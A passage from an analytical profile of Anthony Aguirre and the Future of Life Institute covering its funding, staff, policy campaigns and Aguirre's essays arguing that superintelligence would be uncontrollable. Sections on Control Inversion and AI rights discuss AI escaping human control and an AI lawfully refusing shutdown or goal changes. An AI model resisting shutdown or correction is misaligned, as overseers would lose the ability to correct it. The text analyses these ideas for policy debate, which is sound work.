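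Before the Bletchley summit, FLI published a draft declaration and recommended that governments meet again every six months. Governments scheduled further summits in South Korea and France. FLI also advised Costa Rica on a conference where Latin American countries agreed to support a treaty on autonomous weapons. The conference may be better evidence of FLI's influence than the AI Act, because FLI worked directly with the host and the countries agreed on a specific position.

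FLI achieved less in the United States. In October 2023 Tegmark told a Senate forum that Congress should create a federal agency for AI, set strict cybersecurity standards and make developers of advanced systems liable for harm. Aguirre said FLI had also testified on Capitol Hill. In 2024 FLI concentrated on California's SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, including some of the state's richest companies. The legislature, which had endorsed the nonbinding Asilomar principles in 2018, passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

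FLI's dealings with those companies had changed too. In 2017 it had asked their leaders to sign the principles. For its 2024 AI Safety Index, it had independent experts assess the safety practices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI. They found that the companies trying to build AGI had no adequate plan for keeping it under human control.

### Staff and money

FLI's report on 2023 listed 21 staff besides Aguirre. By July 2026 its staff page listed 37 people, 20 of whom worked on policy. The policy staff included a labour organiser, a head of US state affairs and representatives for Korea and the Middle East. An employee in the Futures programme was FLI's liaison with American religious groups.

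The Future of Life Institute's spending almost tripled between 2023 and 2025, according to its annual reports and its *Financial Statements* for 2025. The categories differ slightly from year to year.

| Year | Grants | Other programmes | Management | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $9.9 million | $5.4 million | $1.0 million | $16.3 million |
| 2024 | $8.4 million | $7.4 million | $1.6 million | $17.4 million |
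| 2025 | $26.7 million | $17.6 million | $1.9 million | $46.2 million |

FLI kept funding others when it took up advocacy, and grants are still its largest expense. But spending on its other programmes more than tripled in two years. Spending on policy alone rose from $2.2 million in 2023 to $5.3 million in 2024, and in 2025 FLI spent more on marketing and communications ($5.8 million) than on payroll ($5.0 million).

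Some grants also pay for advocacy. In its report on 2023, FLI listed $500,000 for the Center for Humane Technology's work on AI policy and messaging. Technical research received larger sums, including $1.9 million for the safety organisation FAR AI and $1.4 million for a team at the Alignment Research Center that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

Very little of this money comes from the public. FLI raised about $625,000 in 2023 and $85,000 in 2024. In 2025 the Lightcone Foundation, a related charity, gave it $45.2 million, which was 99 per cent of its income. Lightcone therefore probably holds the endowment from Buterin's gift. According to the accounts, FLI's executive director also sits on Lightcone's board, so Aguirre has a role at both the donor and the recipient.

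The Future of Life Institute takes no money from governments, large technology companies or anyone trying to build AGI. It gives Musk's SpaceXAI as an example, though Musk paid for its first research grants. Refusing this money protects FLI from pressure by the companies it criticises, but an organisation with one related donor does not have to convince many people that its campaigns are worth paying for. FLI responds that its five directors keep its positions in line with its mission. One of them, Jaan Tallinn, is a past donor and takes part in decisions under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the others.

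### The Future of Life Foundation and other posts

Aguirre is also on the board of the Future of Life Foundation (FLF), FLI's sister organisation, which exists to start new organisations. Its staff look for gaps in the work on large-scale risks, decide what kind of organisation could fill each one, then recruit and fund founders. FLF hoped to help create three to five organisations a year for five years, according to its undated job advertisement *Researcher (General)*.

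That was ambitious for FLF's size. Aguirre told Filan that it had a staff of two, having "just recently doubled", and had fully launched one organisation, the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), which does technical research on AI policy under Richard Mallah, who also works for FLI. FLF had also taken over Wise Ancestors, which Aguirre called "a little bit of a different angle on extinction". The project, which began with FLI funding, tries to prevent some extinctions of non-human species and to store genetic data from those that might be lost.

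FLI and FLF share staff costs. At the end of 2025, FLF owed FLI $959,308 for payroll and other expenses that FLI had paid on its behalf, and FLI owed FLF $430,343 for consulting fees. These debts arose under a cost-sharing agreement and do not show whether FLI has given FLF any grants, or how much.

Aguirre's current positions at his two older organisations are harder to date. In 2022 he was scientific director of FQxI and president of Metaculus. Later biographies at OECD.AI and Silicon Flatirons, a technology policy centre in Colorado, list him as president of both. They are undated but also list him as the Future of Life Institute's Executive Director, so they are probably from between 2023 and early 2026. Despite Aguirre's title at Metaculus, Turan runs the site. Aguirre still counted Metaculus among his "other hats" in the Filan interview.

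| Organisation | Latest known role | Date of evidence | Earlier role |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | President and CEO | July 2026 | Vice-President (2022), Executive Director (by February 2025) |
| UC Santa Cruz | Adjunct professor of physics | January 2026 | Professor, with the Faggin chair from 2016 to 2025 |
| FLF | Board member | June 2026 | |
| Wise Ancestors | Board member | June 2026 | |
| Lightcone Foundation | Board member | June 2026 | |
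| FQxI | President | Undated, probably 2023 to early 2026 | Scientific director (2022) |
| Metaculus | President | Undated, probably 2023 to early 2026 | President (2022) |

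## Essays and campaigns against superintelligence, 2023 to 2026

In 2019 Aguirre urged people to be "very careful" about aligning advanced AI, which means getting it to do reliably what people want. By the end of 2025 he was arguing that nobody could control superintelligence if companies kept building AI the way they were. In between he was unsure. He told Filan, in the interview where he compared superintelligence to a chief executive working for kindergartners, that the problem of control might be unsolvable, "or it might not". He asked for licensing and a pause because nobody knew whether the problem could be solved.

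On March 5, 2025, the month after that interview came out, Aguirre published an essay of about 60 pages in which he was much less doubtful.

### *Keep the Future Human*

The essay grew out of one he had posted in November 2023, eight months after the pause letter. He said it presented his own view, not FLI's official position, but that the two were compatible. FLI later ran a $100,000 creative contest named after the essay.

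Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, objects to the common definition of AGI as "human-level" AI, because people differ too much for there to be one human level and AI is already far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. He instead defines AGI by its autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing them well). What he calls full AGI has all three at or above the level of top human experts. No single person meets that standard, which is closer to what a large group of leading experts could do together.

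Systems without all three properties worry him less. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, and a language model that only answers questions can be general and intelligent without acting on its own. A system with all three could replace people outright. He expects it would soon lead to superintelligence, because competing companies would keep improving it, customers could not risk falling behind, and it could design its own successors.

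Aguirre wrote that a person in charge of a superintelligence would be like a fern controlling General Motors, even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wants. He supported the comparison with Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics according to which a controller needs, roughly, as many knobs and dials as the controlled system has ways to vary. The law is less decisive than it sounds, because much depends on what the controller is trying to achieve. A thermostat cannot track the air molecules in a room but still keeps the temperature steady. Aguirre wrote only that the impossibility of control "approaches" a mathematical fact. The formal results are less thorough than those of pure mathematics, and he hoped that some quite different kind of AI might have provable safety properties.

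Aguirre proposed four measures to prevent full AGI and superintelligence. Two of them concern computation, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Developers would have to report large amounts of computation, and governments would ban even larger amounts.

| Measure | Total computation | Speed of operation |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reporting above | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second |
| Initial hard cap | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second |

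Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough that OpenAI would have had to report it, but only a fiftieth of the training cap. When Aguirre wrote, no developer had trained a system with as much computation as the cap allowed. The speed that would trigger reporting is about that of 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and the speed cap is 100 times higher, equal to about 100,000 chips. By his estimate, OpenAI's o3 model would have needed roughly 10²⁰ FLOP per second to solve one set of abstract puzzles as fast as a person, so the speed cap would have limited a system like o3 to about human speed on similar problems.

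Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the caps because AI chips are scarce and hard to make. One company, ASML, builds the machines that etch them, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority. Each chip could hold a secret cryptographic key for signing messages, much as phones already do. An inspector could then check where a chip is by timing its replies. If a signed reply arrives within a thousandth of a second, the signal has travelled at most 300 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 150 kilometres away. Similar hardware could limit which other chips a chip connects to, or stop it from working when its licence runs out.

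Better algorithms would weaken the caps. Aguirre cites a study which found that the computation needed for the same performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a system that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would need only about 10²⁵ in five years, which is roughly the threshold for reporting. He accepts that governments would have to keep lowering the cap or eventually replace it with rules based on risk or capability, but he defends the plan as a way to gain time.

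His third measure would make anyone who builds or operates a system that is highly autonomous, general and capable strictly liable for the harm it does, even if nobody can show that they were careless. The law already treats explosives and wild animals this way. Liability would also be joint and several, so everyone responsible for the system would be liable and would have to divide the damages among themselves. Developers could escape the strict rule by showing that their system is small, weak, narrow or passive, or that they have sufficient guarantees of control. Judges could order a halt to dangerous training.

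Strict liability could start sooner than detailed regulation, and it would reward companies for building less dangerous systems. But a company can't pay for more damage than it is worth, so liability is least effective at deterring the disasters Aguirre fears most. He proposes personal liability for executives, in some cases criminal, and concedes that liability is ultimately the wrong tool for preventing large-scale harm. For that he proposes a fourth measure, the licensing system he had described to Filan. At its highest tier, a developer would need guarantees of safety and control before starting work. He defines a guarantee as a probability together with a reason to believe it.

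### Tool AI

Aguirre wants companies to build what he calls Tool AI instead, meaning systems that serve people's purposes and stay under their control. Tool AI may still be dangerous, and he compares it to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger. His favourite example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It solved a problem that scientists had been unable to solve for decades, with about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4.

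Aguirre told the podcaster Spencer Greenberg, in *AI: Autonomous or controllable?* (July 2025), that developers should start from a problem and ask what sort of AI it needs. A personal assistant that manages a calendar, he said, does not also need expertise in virology and nuclear physics. Where a task needs several abilities, he suggested that separate components could work together in ways people can follow, with none of them close to AGI.

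The properties are hard to keep apart. Aguirre admits that pushing hard on one tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that can't easily be made autonomous. Companies would also earn more from systems that replace workers than from systems that help workers. He told Greenberg that the market might favour smaller models because they are cheaper to run, but that it would not steer companies away from AGI without government action.

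Doing without AGI would also delay some benefits. Aguirre calls slower progress against disease "a real cost", but argues that waiting has better odds, since the benefits of a later, safer AGI would still reach almost everyone. They would not reach people who die of a curable disease in the meantime. His argument therefore holds only if the risk of going ahead is large, as he believes it is.

He returned to the case for AI tools in *A Better Path for AI*, a series of essays he discussed in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* (May 2026). The institute's summary of the episode lists four races he opposes: for people's attention, for their emotional attachment, to automate their work, and to build superintelligence. Only the race to superintelligence requires AI more capable than today's. He again proposed liability, limits on access,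 outside safeguards and international cooperation.

### *Control Inversion*

Aguirre was plainer about control with Greenberg than he had been with Filan, saying it was his "personal belief at the moment" that superintelligence would not be controllable. He also distinguished safety from control. Parents try hard to keep their children safe, but the children do not control them. A chief executive can control employees who disagree with everything the company does. Aguirre said that if people ever build superintelligence, they will probably need it to be aligned with them as parents are with their children, because they will not be able to control it.

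Aguirre thought newer models were showing more of the troubling behaviour that alignment theorists had predicted, but he also saw some evidence that the models' ethical views were becoming more coherent. He hoped those views might settle on principles compatible with human well-being.

In August 2025 he applied the argument to AGI in *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity*, warning that any safeguards would be effectively lost once AGI was widely available. In November he published *Control Inversion*, which calls superintelligence "fundamentally uncontrollable by humans". He defines meaningful control as the ability to understand a system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, overrule it and shut it down. He argues that people would lack this control because they would be in a contest with something more capable than themselves, because the gap in speed and complexity would make their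 instructions nearly meaningless, and because competition would push developers to hand over decisions anyway. The title refers to his conclusion that superintelligence would take power from whoever built it, so winning the race to build it would be pointless.

FLI wrote in *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (November 2025) that the work had left Aguirre "more convinced than ever". But his conclusion is less absolute than the word "fundamentally" suggests. He allows that developers might in theory reach a controlled superintelligence by slowly and with extreme care expanding formally verified systems, which come with mathematical proofs about what they will do. That would reverse nearly everything about current practice. His claim is therefore mainly about how companies build AI today, and it doesn't prove that control is impossible by any method, which would be much harder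 to show.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, took the essay seriously in *Import AI 435* (Clark, 2025). He quoted Aguirre's complaint about "a handful of powerful corporations rolling the dice" with everyone's future, and compared reading such papers to watching a film in which people ignore warnings until it is almost too late.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) questions the definition of control, starting with whether people care about dictating what other things do or about achieving what they themselves want. On the second view, people could lose some control to AI far weaker than superintelligence, and that possibility is not new. They might also keep control of what matters to them even if they couldn't overrule a powerful AI. Aguirre's example of parents and children allows for that, but he told Greenberg that most people find the idea of AI outside their control alarming.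 He would leave such a choice to a worldwide public discussion, once scientists understand AI much better.

Aguirre's most recent argument about control is in a podcast FLI released on December 2, 2026, called *Give AI Rights, Lose Control Forever*. The title's claim fits his definition of control, because an AI with a right to continued existence, or a right to keep its goals, could lawfully refuse two of the five things he thinks people must be able to do. This doesn't rule out all protections for AI. Laws against cruelty protect animals without giving them power over anyone, and similar rules for AI would leave people free to switch it off.

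### Statements and petitions

In October 2025, FLI launched a public campaign against superintelligence with a statement calling for a ban on its development until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it. More than 120,000 people, including employees of leading AI companies, signed the statement in just over a month. That was over three times as many as had signed the pause letter.

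Unlike the pause letter, the new statement set no time limit, so the ban might never end if scientists never agreed. The proposed ban was narrower than the one in Aguirre's essay because it did not cover AGI. The statement also did not specify who would judge whether scientists agreed or how much public support was enough, so it was easier to sign than to turn into law.

At the time, the Future of Life Institute was also trying to protect existing laws. AI companies wanted Congress to override state AI rules through a clause in a defence bill, and FLI asked its readers to contact their representatives. The Senate had rejected a similar measure 99 to 1 a few months earlier.

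In 2026 FLI gave its campaigns names that echoed Aguirre's essay. It released the Pro-Human AI Declaration in March, and it also lists the Pro-Human Assembly 2026 and Protect What's Human among its recent work. In September, Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026) covered a petition and featured Aguirre, who warned that unchecked AI development could end with machines running civilisation. World leaders at the United Nations called that month for restraint in the superintelligence race, and FLI welcomed the call but asked for practical solutions.

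*The MisAnthropic Statement*, the best-known AI safety campaign of that autumn, appeared on November 18, ahead of Anthropic's first sale of shares to the public. The signatories accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, of weakening its safety pledges, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors. They concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". About 430 people had signed by the following evening, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026).

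Tegmark signed it as a professor at MIT and as FLI's founder and chair, but his signature does not make it a statement by FLI or Aguirre. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that the centre, a separate nonprofit, had signed as an organisation. Not everyone who signed shared FLI's aims. Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) points out that the signatories included Guillaume Verdon, who as "Beff Jezos" is a leading voice of e/acc, a movement that wants AI to advance faster. Verdon and Tegmark could agree that Anthropic's safety claims were misleading while disagreeing about whether anyone should slow AI development.

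Tegmark had been kinder to Anthropic nine months earlier, in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (February 2026). He commended Anthropic, OpenAI and researchers across the industry for opposing autonomous killing and mass surveillance. But he added that people's safety should not depend on a company's internal policy, so he was already asking for laws rather than trusting Anthropic.

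Anthropic had answered the central charge before the statement appeared. In June 2026 it suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its global peers agreed to it and someone could enforce the agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). AI company leaders also argue that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. Nate Soares, who signed the statement, replied to that defence in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He was unsure whether building superintelligence could be right in such circumstances, but confident that anyone who did so had an even greater duty to try to change those circumstances.

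### Rivals, enforcement and resilience

Anthropic's condition reflects the main practical objection to Aguirre's plan, that a country which stops may lose to one which continues. Aguirre replies that no government needs to trust its rivals' goodwill. He argues that if nobody can control superintelligence, the Chinese Communist Party would lose its power by building it as surely as the US government would, so both should refuse out of self-interest. They could then stop everyone else by controlling the chips. He compares this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which worked once the United States and the Soviet Union wanted it.

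The comparison helps him less than he suggests. The treaty let both superpowers keep their bombs, whereas he is asking the two leading AI powers to give up the technology itself. His better precedent is armies of cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, which countries could probably create but have chosen not to. His reply would also persuade only governments that share his view on whether superintelligence can be controlled. A government that saw even a modest chance of controlling it might gamble, especially if it suspected a rival of doing the same. Aguirre told Greenberg that such a plan fails if either side believes it can stay in charge, and that this is "unfortunately where we are right now". He therefore calls persuading decision-makers his "job one".

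Another worry is that whoever can switch off the world's AI chips to enforce the rules would have great power over everyone who uses them. Aguirre answers that the rules would bind only a few large companies. Inspectors would see how much computation a data centre uses but not its data or models, and anyone could examine the monitoring software. Permission to run a chip could require signatures from several authorities, so that none could shut it down or unlock it alone.

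Shared control is a good answer, but it is optional in his design. By default, the company that sells the chips would hold the controls, which would give still more power to a firm like Nvidia. As hardware gets faster, a fixed limit would also cover smaller and smaller groups of chips. Aguirre acknowledges that within a country his scheme looks much like nationalising computation. He considers that safer than a merger between governments and AI companies, and he doubts that making models freely available would spread power, because users can remove their safeguards. To share the gains more widely, he suggests publicly owned AI, payment for the people whose data trains it, and public funds that hold stock in AI companies.

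In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan challenged the priority Aguirre gives to superintelligence. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but do not assume that this leads to superintelligence. They think the speed at which people and organisations change will determine how fast AI affects the world. They want institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

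Aguirre answered part of this in his earlier work. He also wants stronger institutions, and thinks decent ones with AI tools could probably manage Tool AI. He does not expect them to keep up with AGI, which could work many times faster than people and improve itself. The two sides disagree most about speed. If organisations determine the pace of change, there will be time to adapt and strict limits on computation will look less urgent, but resilience built over decades will come too late if AI can improve itself and act without them.

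Yet they have more in common than Aguirre's campaigns suggest. He told Greenberg that his biggest fear, ahead of a rogue AI, was that AI would speed up a society that already pursues simple targets such as attention and company revenue, until institutions had no chance to correct the damage. A cap on computation would do little to prevent this, because models far below the cap can already serve those targets. For this danger he proposes rules on privacy and manipulation, and AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users' interests ahead of those of the company that made them.
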